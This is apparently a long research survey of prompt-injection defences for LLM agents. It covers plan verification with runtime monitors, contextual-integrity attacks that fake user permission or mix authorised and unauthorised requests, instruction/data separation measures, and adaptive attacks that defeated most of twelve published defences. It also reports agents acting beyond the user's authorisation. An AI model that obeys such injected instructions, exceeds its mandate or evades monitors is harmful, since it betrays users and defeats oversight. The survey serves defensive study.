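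To repair the plan, the model has to add the missing flown-status check and cancel only if it returns true. Adding the call alone isn't enough, because the check may return false and Dafny verifies that case too.

The model gets up to eight retries. If no plan passes every check, Soteria uses the best one and warns the agent about the rules it couldn't prove. Soteria also keeps a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds, which the model combines. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed with the library, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

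### When the agent departs from the plan

Soteria's plan is advisory. The language model that carries out the task is given the remaining steps as a flowchart, which gets shorter as results arrive, but it can still call any tool. If the customer also asks about a second reservation, the agent can look it up even though the plan doesn't mention it. (A strict mode for high-stakes work allows only the steps in the plan.) In CaMeL, by contrast, the agent can take only the actions in its program.

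The runtime monitor is the part that prevents violations. Like Agent-C, it checks each proposed call against the record of earlier ones. If the agent tries to cancel a reservation without the flown-status check, the monitor blocks the call and identifies the missing check. The monitor also compares each tool's output with its postcondition. If a tool doesn't behave as its contract specifies, Soteria stops the task, because the proof about the plan relied on that contract.

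Some rules require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. A monitor can't enforce such a rule by blocking the write, so Soteria checks that every successful path through the plan includes the later step. When the task ends, it also looks for required steps that weren't taken.

### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from a newer version of tau-bench, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer jobs involving files, documents and command lines. They compared it with an unguarded agent, two other rule-based monitors (AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts), and NeMo Guardrails, in which a language model judges each call.

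In the table, "completed" is the share of tasks the unguarded agent finished, whether or not it broke a rule. "Success" is the share of tasks finished without breaking a rule. "Best other" is the highest success rate among the unguarded agent and the three other defences.

| Benchmark | Model | Unguarded: completed | Unguarded: success | Best other: success | Soteria: success | Cost per task, unguarded | Cost per task, Soteria |
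|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 34.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% | $0.03 | $0.13 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 62.0% | $0.02 | $0.13 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% | $0.08 | $0.13 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 | $0.80 |
| Retail | GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2% | 20.2% | 20.2% | 35.1% | $0.04 | $0.15 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7% | 34.2% | 38.6% | 45.6% | $0.03 | $0.13 |
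| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6% | 31.6% | 31.6% | 56.1% | $0.07 | $0.20 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37 | $0.64 |
| Toolathlon | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 11.6% | $0.05 | $0.03 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 16.3% | $0.21 | $0.04 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.3% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 9.3% | $0.34 | $0.08 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97 | $0.43 |

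Soteria had 100% conformance in all twelve rows, so every task it completed also counts as a success. No other defence exceeded 93% in any row.

The largest gain, for Opus 4.6 on retail tasks, came mostly from getting the agent to act rather than from preventing violations. Without a guard, the agent often looked up the customer, the order and the product, then handed the case to a human instead of making the change. It took the required action in only 57% of the tasks that called for one, whereas the guarded agent had a plan that specified exactly what to do next. The unguarded agent may also have been weaker than usual, because all the models ran with low reasoning effort where that setting existed. In Kamath and colleagues' tests on the original retail tasks, the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 76.5% of cases without a guard, though the two benchmarks and sets of rules differ.

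Soteria cost between 1.7 and 6.7 times as much as the unguarded agent on the airline and retail tasks, because it writes a new plan whenever the customer replies. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, it cost less than the unguarded agent with every model.

But on Toolathlon the two Claude models completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without it. Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 tasks unguarded and 8 with Soteria, and Haiku 4.5 completed 7 and 4. Soteria still comes out ahead if success means completing a task without breaking a rule, because unguarded Opus broke a rule in 8 of its 13 completed tasks and unguarded Haiku in 5 of its 7. How much these violations matter depends on the rule. Some rules prevent serious damage, such as a ban on deleting whole directories from the command line, while others require good habits, such as listing a folder before writing to it. Someone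 whose agent skipped that step and still produced the right file might well prefer the unguarded agent, which completed more tasks.

The success rates in the table come from a single run. He and colleagues also ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight to save money. Soteria succeeded in 50.8% of tasks on average and AgentSpec in 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria's advantage in these runs was clearer in conformance, at 100% against 91.2%.

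### The monitor does most of the work

To find out what each part contributes, He and colleagues added the parts one at a time on the 50 airline tasks, starting with an agent that wrote a plan but had no verification, sub-plans or monitor.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: completed | Success | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: completed | Success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 54% | 44% | 13 | 58% | 32% | 27 |
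| With verification | 56% | 46% | 10 | 56% | 32% | 24 |
| With sub-plans too | 54% | 50% | 12 | 62% | 38% | 22 |
| With the monitor too | 60% | 60% | 0 | 62% | 62% | 0 |

Verifying the plan reduced violations only from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini. The monitor reduced both to zero. Verification probably helped so little because a proof about a plan doesn't apply to an agent that doesn't follow it. With sub-plans, almost all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed verification, yet the agent still broke the rules 12 times.

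The monitor also produced the largest gains in success. With Gemini, the share of tasks completed stayed at 62%, but the share completed without a violation rose from 38% to 62%. The agent seems to have recovered well when the monitor blocked a call, and the plan may have helped it do so. The experiment can't show whether it did, because no version used the monitor without a plan. The closest comparison is AgentSpec, which enforced a translation of the same rules without a plan, but it let some violations through, so it isn't an equivalent monitor.

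### How far the conformance result reaches

He and colleagues counted violations with the same rules that the monitor enforces, so a monitor that works correctly will score 100% almost by definition, even if the rules omit parts of the airline's policy. The result confirms that the monitor enforces the rules it is given, which AgentSpec and the other defences did not manage to do, but it doesn't show that the agent followed the policy in every respect.

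Some of the listed rules are looser than the policy they encode. The airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the formula accepts either amount in either case. The researchers say the policy does not permit upgrading a reservation to make it eligible for cancellation, but none of the 24 airline rules forbids this. An agent could do it and still have perfect conformance if it ran the flown-status check and looked up the upgraded reservation again.

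The researchers also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. This is a sensible way to improve rules, and a company would do the same after an incident, but the final rules probably fit these 207 tasks better than they would fit new ones. A fairer test would finalize the rules first and then have independent reviewers look for violations of the written policy.

The main evaluation had no attacker either. The monitor would block a forbidden call even if an injection had caused it, but rules written to catch honest mistakes may not forbid what an attacker wants. Soteria's rules for sending email in Toolathlon require a subject, some text and an address containing an @ sign. If an injection told the agent to email private files to a stranger, the email could meet all three requirements. The retail rules require that an order belong to the customer who asks about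 it, but the 24 airline rules include no such requirement for cancellations, so a malicious customer might be able to cancel someone else's trip without breaking any of them.

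## The view that context decides, so no fixed boundary is enough

Soteria's email rules would let an agent write to a stranger because they check only the form of the address. A stricter rule could allow messages only to known contacts, but it would also block a user's first email to a new plumber. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that any fixed rule will either block some proper actions or let some attacks through. Abdelnabi was one of the researchers who introduced indirect prompt injection in 2023.

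Suppose a tenant tells her assistant, "Do what the landlord's email asks", and the email asks her to pay the rent into a new account. Most defences treat an email as data and take instructions only from the user, but here the user has turned the email into an instruction. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give a similar example of a document containing a request to send a report to a certain address. The request is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but only content to summarise if she asked for a summary.

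### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian build on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy. Under this theory, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its setting. For example, a doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

In this theory, each norm has five parameters. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply them to an agent's actions as well as to what it discloses. For the rent payment, they would be:

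- The sender is whoever made the request, which may or may not be the landlord.
- The receiver is whoever holds the new account.
- The subject is the person whose data or interests are at stake, here mainly the tenant.
- The information type is the kind of data or action requested, here a payment.
- The transmission principle is the authority for the action, here the tenant's instruction and whatever limits she had in mind.

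An agent that gets all five right must still judge whether the action is legitimate, for instance whether it serves the tenant's interests.

An attacker can exploit this in three ways. He can misrepresent the flow by giving a false value for a parameter, such as who sent the request or who approved it. He can manipulate the norms by arguing that the action is right, perhaps because the user will lose something if the agent waits. Or he can mix flows by putting an authorised request and an unauthorised one in the same message, so that the agent takes permission for the first as permission for both.

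### Emails that claim permission

To test how well models judge context, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which claimed in only one of them that the assistant already had permission to reply.

Two of Meta's injection filters, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could barely tell the versions apart. They scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because they detect typical injection wording and the emails had none. The filters also received only the email, which isn't enough to tell whether the user really gave permission.

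The researchers then gave the emails to two assistants that could send replies. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3-70B still replied to 49.8% of the neutral emails and 54.0% of those claiming permission. Meta's SecAlign-70B, a version of the same model trained to resist injections, replied to 85.1% and 88.2%. The false claim of permission added only three or four points, and most of the errors came from going beyond the user's request. This may be partly because the assistants were instructed to send appropriate emails without asking the user first.

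Neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 more conventional injections. But when told to report suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign flagged only 54.6%.

In a harder test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both the attacker and the assistant in 150 of the scenarios. The original emails had succeeded in 0.67% of cases. When the attacker could revise its emails after seeing how the assistant responded, it succeeded in 96.7%, usually by making the permission appear to come from the user. Without further changes, the revised emails succeeded in 63.3% of cases against GPT-5.4, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro.

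These results are strong evidence that a model's own judgement is a poor safeguard, but not evidence against fixed boundaries. The user in this test never authorised sending an email. A plan written from her request alone would have had no step for sending one, so the attacks would have failed against a system like CaMeL.

Attacks on the norms succeeded in 79.0% of cases against GPT-5.2 but rarely against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat these figures as exploratory because the attacking model often broke the rule against inventing prior agreements.

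### Mistakes without an attacker

Two further tests had no attacker. In the first, a user let the assistant handle one kind of request from a colleague, and the colleague later asked for something outside that scope. When this was the colleague's first request after the user gave permission, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried it out in 29.9% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 32.2% and GPT-5.4 in 36.2%. After the assistant had handled between one and ten permitted requests, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%. The assistants were still willing to carry out permitted requests, so they had not simply become more cautious. The researchers warn that an attacker who shapes those early exchanges could teach the assistant the wrong limits.

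In the second test, one email thread contained two requests from a colleague, one for an internal task that the user had authorised and one for a message to an outside contact that she had not. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed her approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. A simple stated boundary therefore worked well here, and a runtime monitor could have enforced it in the cases where GPT-5.2 still sent the message.

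### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's broader claim is that no policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some proper actions. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent has to decide using what it can observe, and it can verify only part of that.
2. For some action, two situations look exactly the same to the agent. In one the action is appropriate. In the other an attacker has created the same appearance, and the action is inappropriate.
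3. Because the situations look the same, the agent acts with the same probability $p$ in both.
4. Therefore the agent can't avoid both carrying out the attack and blocking the proper action.

Call the appropriate situation $w^+$ and the attack $w^-$. Then

$$\Pr(\text{act} \mid w^-) + \Pr(\text{block} \mid w^+) = p + (1 - p) = 1$$

so at least one of the two errors has a probability of one half or more.

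In the rent example, the landlord may have changed banks, or someone may have broken into his mailbox and sent the same email. An assistant that sees only the email must treat the two cases alike. If the tenant phones the landlord on a number she already has, she can tell the two cases apart, and the theorem no longer applies.

A simple theorem proves that the fourth statement follows from the first three. The second statement is an assumption, and the researchers say the theorem doesn't show that such a pair exists in every deployment. They argue informally that such pairs will be common, because an attacker can invent endless contexts while each verification method covers only some of them. This is plausible for an assistant that deals with strangers all day, but much less so for one that only pays a fixed rent to saved payees.

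### Forbidding an action outright

The theorem also covers a defence that never allows the action. In that case $p = 0$, so the attack never succeeds, but the agent also always blocks the proper action. Despite the paper's title, an agent can therefore be completely safe from a particular attack if its user accepts losing a function.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of emails that look like the landlord's are fraudulent, that paying a fraudster costs $a$, and that blocking a genuine payment costs $b$. The expected loss is

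$$q\,p\,a + (1 - q)(1 - p)\,b$$

and blocking every such payment is the better policy whenever $qa > (1-q)b$. If a fraudulent payment costs $1,000 and a delayed one costs $10, this is true once about 1% of the emails are fraudulent. For payments to new accounts, a ban with an option to ask the user is probably sensible. It makes less sense for low-risk actions that the user needs often, such as answering a question about when she will be home.

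### When a planner has to let the email decide

If an isolated planner receives only "Do what the landlord's email asks", it must either allow every tool, which gives no protection, or allow only reading, which prevents it from completing the task.

A developer could instead let the assistant choose from a short list of actions based on the email. The list might include confirming a repair visit, sending a meter reading or paying the usual rent into the saved account. A symbolic planner can also take its goal from the email while its preconditions stay fixed, so it can't plan a payment to an unverified account, whatever the goal.

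A fixed list of allowed actions limits the damage, but it doesn't settle whether a listed action is right. Confirming a repair visit is harmless if the landlord has sent a plumber, but it could let a burglar in if someone else wrote the email. The developer has to be willing to let an attacker trigger anything on the list.

Labelling the landlord as a trusted source doesn't solve the problem either. Chang and colleagues point out that a trusted source may pass on malicious text, and that trusting a source doesn't mean authorising every instruction in it. They add that blocking all influence from untrusted sources can make the user's task impossible.

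Current systems usually ask the user to approve the action, but the attacker can then try to deceive the user. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks like these the deepest open problem for defences that check actions, because nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks can be made secure.

### A gap in the benchmarks

Researchers have tested few defences on context-dependent tasks, in which the user authorises the agent to decide what to do from what it reads. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 papers published up to October 2025. It found that none of the five main benchmarks included such tasks, and that 34 of the 41 defences reviewed could not handle them on their own. A defence that ignores everything in an email can look both secure and useful on a benchmark where no task requires the agent to follow an email's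 instructions.

Wang and colleagues built the AgentPI benchmark to fill this gap and used it to test several defences with GPT-4o-mini. In one type of task, the user tells the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the attacker adds a command to that file. Progent stopped nearly all of these attacks, but with Progent in place, the agent's success rate on AgentPI fell below 30% even without attacks. Progent did little against attacks that changed a value, faked a condition or corrupted a calculation, because they led to tool calls that it allowed. *ARGUS* (2026) introduced a similar benchmark, AgentLure, in which the user's request leaves details open and the attacker fits the injection to the context.

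*AutoDojo* sorts AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text. With no defence, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of cases where the text determined the action, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more specific kinds of request. Progent kept the rate at or below 11% for every kind, partly because it often limited the agent to read-only tools when the request named no action. Overall task success fell by at most seven points, but such requests are rare in AgentDojo, so success on them could have fallen much further with little effect on the average.

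### Narrower agents and what they give up

Supporters of fixed plans reply that most agents don't need this much freedom. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), who include some of CaMeL's developers, think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They recommend building agents for particular jobs and making it impossible for untrusted text to trigger a consequential action. A customer-service agent, for example, could choose from a fixed list of actions and never see the results of those actions.

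Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also argue that an email assistant's choice and order of actions should very rarely depend on untrusted data. But in one of their examples, a user asks the assistant to answer an email with whatever information the sender wants. The assistant always reads the email, searches the inbox and replies, but the sender decides what it searches for. They acknowledge that a hidden injection could make the assistant find and send sensitive information without changing the plan.

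Narrower agents also can't do some useful work. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan partway through and follow at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the tasks when nobody attacked, and attacks succeeded in 37.8% of cases. With CaMeL, both figures were zero. With DRIFT, which can revise its initial plan, the agent completed 30.0% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded in 0.8% of cases.

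SecAlign did better than its results on the paired emails might suggest. It completed 55.0% of the tasks, compared with 10.0% for the Llama model it was built from, and attacks succeeded in 9.0% of cases, compared with 11.9%. Its training may have made it more likely to use tools, which could explain both sets of results, since using tools helps when the user wants action and hurts when the user only wants a summary.

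The comparison puts CaMeL at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues told the agents not to ask for confirmation, which removed CaMeL's usual fallback, although confirmation alone would not have added the missing steps to its program. They also chose only tasks that require replanning, though by their count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks do. Neither benchmark measures how often real users make such requests, and how much usefulness a narrower agent loses depends heavily on the job it is built for.

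## Can a model or a filter tell instructions from data?

Much of the disagreement over defences is about whether software can recognise injected instructions. If it can, developers can train the model to ignore them, or filter them out, and let the agent read any text. Otherwise, something outside the model has to limit what the agent does.

English, unlike SQL, has no grammar that separates commands from content, so a model has to use context to tell them apart. Narisetty and colleagues add that developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. This helps make chatbots useful, since people put their requests before, after or in the middle of pasted text.

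An injection doesn't have to sound like a command either. Pai (2026), in *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, had agents draw conclusions from financial, legal and general documents, such as how risky a fund is. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed an injection that openly ordered it to reach a different conclusion, but it followed 14.4% of those worded like ordinary professional text. Llama Guard 4, a safety filter from Meta, only lowered this to 11.1%. Having a model paraphrase each document first lowered it to 4.4%, though the attacks were not designed to survive paraphrasing. (Gemini 2.0 Flash was more vulnerable to the open commands, at 38.9% against 21.1%.)

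In nearly two-thirds of the successful attacks that Pai classified, the agent's answer had the same form as a legitimate one. A filter could hardly have caught these attacks without knowing how risky the fund really was. A prompt injection of this kind is almost the same as a false account number on a bill.

### Measuring the separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a way to measure how well a model keeps the two apart. Let $g(s, d)$ be the distribution of a model's responses when $s$ is its instruction and $d$ is its data. The researchers add a short unrelated request $x$, the probe, to one or the other and compare the responses:

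$$\mathrm{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,D\big(g(s,\ x+d),\ g(s+x,\ d)\big)\right]$$

Here $D$ measures how much two distributions differ. A model scores zero if it responds the same way wherever the probe appears, and high if it answers the probe when it appears in the instructions but treats it as text to process when it appears in the data.

Nobody can calculate this exactly, because a model has too many possible responses. The researchers therefore chose probes with a telltale answer. In one example the task is to judge the sentiment of a paragraph, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" turns up in the response, the model has almost certainly answered the probe. Let $I_i$ be 1 if the telltale word appears when probe $i$ is among the instructions, and $D_i$ be 1 if it appears when the probe is in the data. The practical scores are

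$$\widehat{\mathrm{sep}} = \frac{\sum_i I_i(1 - D_i)}{\sum_i I_i}, \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{utility}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i I_i$$

If a model answers 80 of 100 probes placed among its instructions, and still answers 60 of those 80 when they are placed in the data, its separation score is 25% and its utility is 80%.

The table shows some results on the 9,160 cases in the researchers' SEP dataset. Each cell gives separation first and utility second.

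| Model | No special measures | Best prompt found | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% / 83.3% | 95.3% / 96.6% | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% / 79.2% | 89.5% / 83.2% | Not tested |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 30.8% / 86.0% | 49.8% / 74.0% | 98.4% / 51.6% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 44.3% / 83.3% | 62.6% / 59.7% | 93.3% / 16.5% |
| Average of seven open models | 37.5% / 67.8% | 52.6% / 62.3% | 95.5% / 50.0% |

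Fine-tuning produced high separation, but Llama 2 then answered only 16.5% of the probes it should have answered. GPT-4 did very well once its prompt explained which part was data, though it still answered hundreds of probes it should not have. It may also have had an advantage, because the researchers used GPT-4 to write much of the dataset.

The first column probably makes the models look worse than they were, because the researchers put the data in the user's turn, where models learn to expect instructions. The other columns may make them look better than they were, because the probes are harmless questions and nobody was trying to trick the model.

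The definition also requires someone to have already decided which text is data. If emails count as data, a model that separates instructions from data perfectly would not carry out the requests in the landlord's email, even when the tenant wants her assistant to do so.

### Marking data inside the model

In a standard language model, a word enters the network as the same list of numbers (its embedding) whether it came from the user or from a stranger's email. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes this by rotating the embedding of each word in the data by 90 degrees. It takes the numbers in pairs and turns every pair $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$. The software around the model decides what counts as data, so an attacker can't undo the rotation by imitating the developer's delimiters.

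Six open models were fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, with no attacks in the training data. Separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than for standard models with the same training. On one set of injections hidden in text, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%.

Other results were weaker. On another benchmark, injections succeeded in 41.3% of cases with the ASIDE version of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 43.3% for the standard version. A simple classifier could tell instructions from data perfectly from the first layer of the ASIDE version, so the information was available inside the model, but the model still had to learn to act on it.

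*ASIDE* covers only single exchanges, whereas an agent reads and acts over many rounds. *Heads of Security* (2026) adapted the method to models that reason before answering. It reported an attack success rate of 8.7% in one configuration, but found that the method made models worse at calling tools.

*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) goes further and builds the origin of each token into attention, the mechanism through which tokens influence one another. With Llama 3 8B, at most 0.69% of attacks succeeded on any of four test sets, compared with between 68% and 90% when the origin signal was switched off. This is good evidence that the signal helps block attacks, but the figures come from fixed attacks on a small model.

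*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) presents a proof that no model can prevent every injection if it represents instructions and data in the same way and nothing enforces a separation between them. The proof does not establish how rare successful attacks could become.

### Jia and colleagues' retests

StruQ and SecAlign are two of the defences that fine-tune a model on attacked examples. Their developers reported attack success close to zero. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, found that these results came mainly from tests using a single injected command, which told the model to print a fixed word. They tested the same models on thousands of combinations of user tasks and injected tasks.

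The table shows how well each version of Llama 3 8B performed the attacker's task, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first number in each cell is for seven language tasks, such as spam detection, and the second is for multiple-choice questions. An optimised attack uses the model's parameters to search for text that makes the model perform the attacker's task.

| Version | Handwritten attack | Optimised attack | Optimised attack adapted to the defence |
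|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.52 / 0.46 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.88 |

StruQ gave no protection against the adapted attack. SecAlign still stopped about half of these attacks on the language tasks, an improvement on the undefended model. The optimised attacks take a lot of compute to run, so the last two columns cover only 50 and 25 cases. They also require the model's parameters, which attackers have only for open models. But closed models had problems too. GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained to rank messages by their source, scored 0.68 and 0.75 against the handwritten attack alone.

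Researchers often rate a detector by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless text. A detector can rank every attack above every harmless text, for an AUC of 1, and still fail because its threshold for flagging text is too high or too low. Attention Tracker, which looks for unusual patterns of attention inside a model, had an AUC of 1.00 on the multiple-choice questions but missed 69% of the attacks. It missed all of them when Jia and colleagues adapted the attack. Meta's PromptGuard caught every attack in the basic test, but it also flagged 84% to 89% of the harmless texts.

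### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran a larger test in October 2025. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They chose twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks:

- Three change the prompt, for example by marking untrusted text or by repeating the user's request after it.
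- Three train the model on attacks, including StruQ and MetaSecAlign, a later version of SecAlign.
- Four are separate detectors that screen text.
- Two rely on a hidden test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

In every attack, the attacker tried a text, saw how the defended system responded and revised the text. For most defences, a language model did the revising. More than 500 people also took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. Ten of the twelve defences failed in about 90% of cases or more on at least one model. The exceptions were the detector PIGuard, which failed in 71% of cases, and Data Sentinel, where the attacker got the model to do a different task with over 80% accuracy.

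The table gives results for 80 AgentDojo cases. "Fixed" is AgentDojo's standard attack, and "adaptive" is the automated search, which had up to 800 tries per case. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks Gemini 2.5 Pro solved with each defence.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed | Adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: fixed | Adaptive | Ordinary tasks solved (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
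| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Repeating the request | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

MetaSecAlign, which is a model in its own right, went from 5% to 96%.

These percentages are a much stricter measure than a success rate per attempt, because a case counts as broken even if only one of 800 tries succeeds. But the search rarely needed that many. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 to 46 tries, depending on the defence. The search also had help that a real attacker might lack, such as the detector's confidence score after each try.

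GPT-5 Mini was clearly harder to attack than the other models. With spotlighting, it withstood the search in more than half of cases. Nasr and colleagues think that a larger budget would break it too, but did not test this. In the 29 situations that both people and the search attempted, at least one of their human competitors succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. People often needed many attempts. With MELON protecting GPT-5, only 1% to 2% of their submissions worked.

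Nasr and colleagues say that detectors can still block unsophisticated attacks, which may be most of what an ordinary user faces. PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other detectors, but Gemini solved only about half as many ordinary tasks with it.

### Why fixed tests had looked so good

A fixed test measures the average success of attacks that somebody wrote before the defence existed. Let $v(a, f)$ be 1 if attack $a$ works on the defended system $f$ and 0 otherwise. The fixed test reports the average of $v(a, f)$ over a set $A_0$ of old attacks. An attacker who can keep trying cares about

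$$\max_{a \in A} v(a, f)$$

where $A$ is everything he could find with the time and money he has. If one text in a thousand works, the average is 0.1% but the maximum is 1.

Results for GPT-5 Mini show how misleading the average can be. The fixed attack never succeeded against it, even without a defence, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases against the undefended model. A developer who tested a useless filter with only the fixed attack could therefore have reported an attack success rate of zero.

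Training on known attacks makes the gap wider. Nasr and colleagues point to earlier research on image classifiers, which stayed vulnerable after training on a fixed set of altered images. Training gave much protection only when it searched for new attacks as it went along, and only against the kind of attack it searched for. Developers who keep attacking their own models are following a version of this approach, so their models won't necessarily fail as badly as StruQ and MetaSecAlign did. In Anthropic's own tests of newer models, no attacks succeeded in the browser test, but many succeeded in coding once the attacker had trained for longer.

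Some developers now test their own defences with adaptive attacks. *SpanGuard* (2026) describes a filter that divides a tool's output into blocks and checks each block for instructions the user did not authorise. The paper reports that the filter held up well against two searches modelled on the one in Nasr and colleagues' study. This is encouraging, but the developers chose the attacks, and the twelve earlier defences had also looked strong when their own developers tested them.

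### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A filter runs on everything the agent reads, so it has to use little compute and is usually much smaller than the model behind it. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for any varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

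The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that is quick to set up but slow to solve. The best-known one asks for

$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq$$

where $p$ and $q$ are large primes. Someone who knows only $n$ has to square $r$ over and over, $t$ times in a row, and extra computers don't help. Someone who knows $p$ and $q$ can replace the exponent with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. Take $p = 7$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$. The slow way needs ten squarings. The shortcut divides $2^{10} = 1024$ by 60, which leaves 4, so the answer is $2^4 = 16$.

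In the proof, the attacker sets a puzzle, uses its solution to encrypt a harmful request, and hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the random choices used to generate an innocent-looking text. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, but the model does, and it can then follow the request.

This assumes that time-lock puzzles are slow to solve and that the filter has much less computing time than the model. Ball and colleagues also prove versions that defeat any filter running in polynomial time (roughly, any practical one). These need only standard cryptography, either one-way functions or public-key encryption, but the model must hold a secret key and, in effect, cooperate with the attacker.

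The theorem shows that such a model, designed to decode hidden messages, can exist. It doesn't show that any model on the market behaves this way, or how often an ordinary filter will miss an ordinary injection. It also doesn't cover detectors that can read the model's internal workings. In practice, it probably means that a small filter can miss whatever only the larger model can understand, such as a request in a language the filter handles badly.

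A similar theorem covers filters on a model's output, including filters that run for longer than the model itself. It applies only where harm is hard to recognise because, as Ball and colleagues note, a filter is trivial to build if anyone can easily check whether an output is harmful. It is easy to check whether a payment goes to a saved payee, so the theorem does not rule out a runtime monitor that restricts payments to saved payees.

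### Do the 2026 results in complexity theory change this?

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which underlies many claims that particular problems are hard. The hypothesis concerned satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). It said that, for formulas in a standard form with $n$ variables, the worst-case time needed to solve this problem grows at least as fast as $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$.

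The refutation doesn't remove the assumptions that Ball and colleagues need. An algorithm can beat every bound of the form $2^{cn}$ and still be too slow to use. For example, one with a running time of $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ would need about $10^{30}$ steps for 10,000 variables. According to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026), Anthropic's algorithm is faster than brute force only for problems with more than $10^{10000}$ variables. Cryptography also needs problems that are hard in typical cases, whereas the refuted hypothesis was about the worst case.

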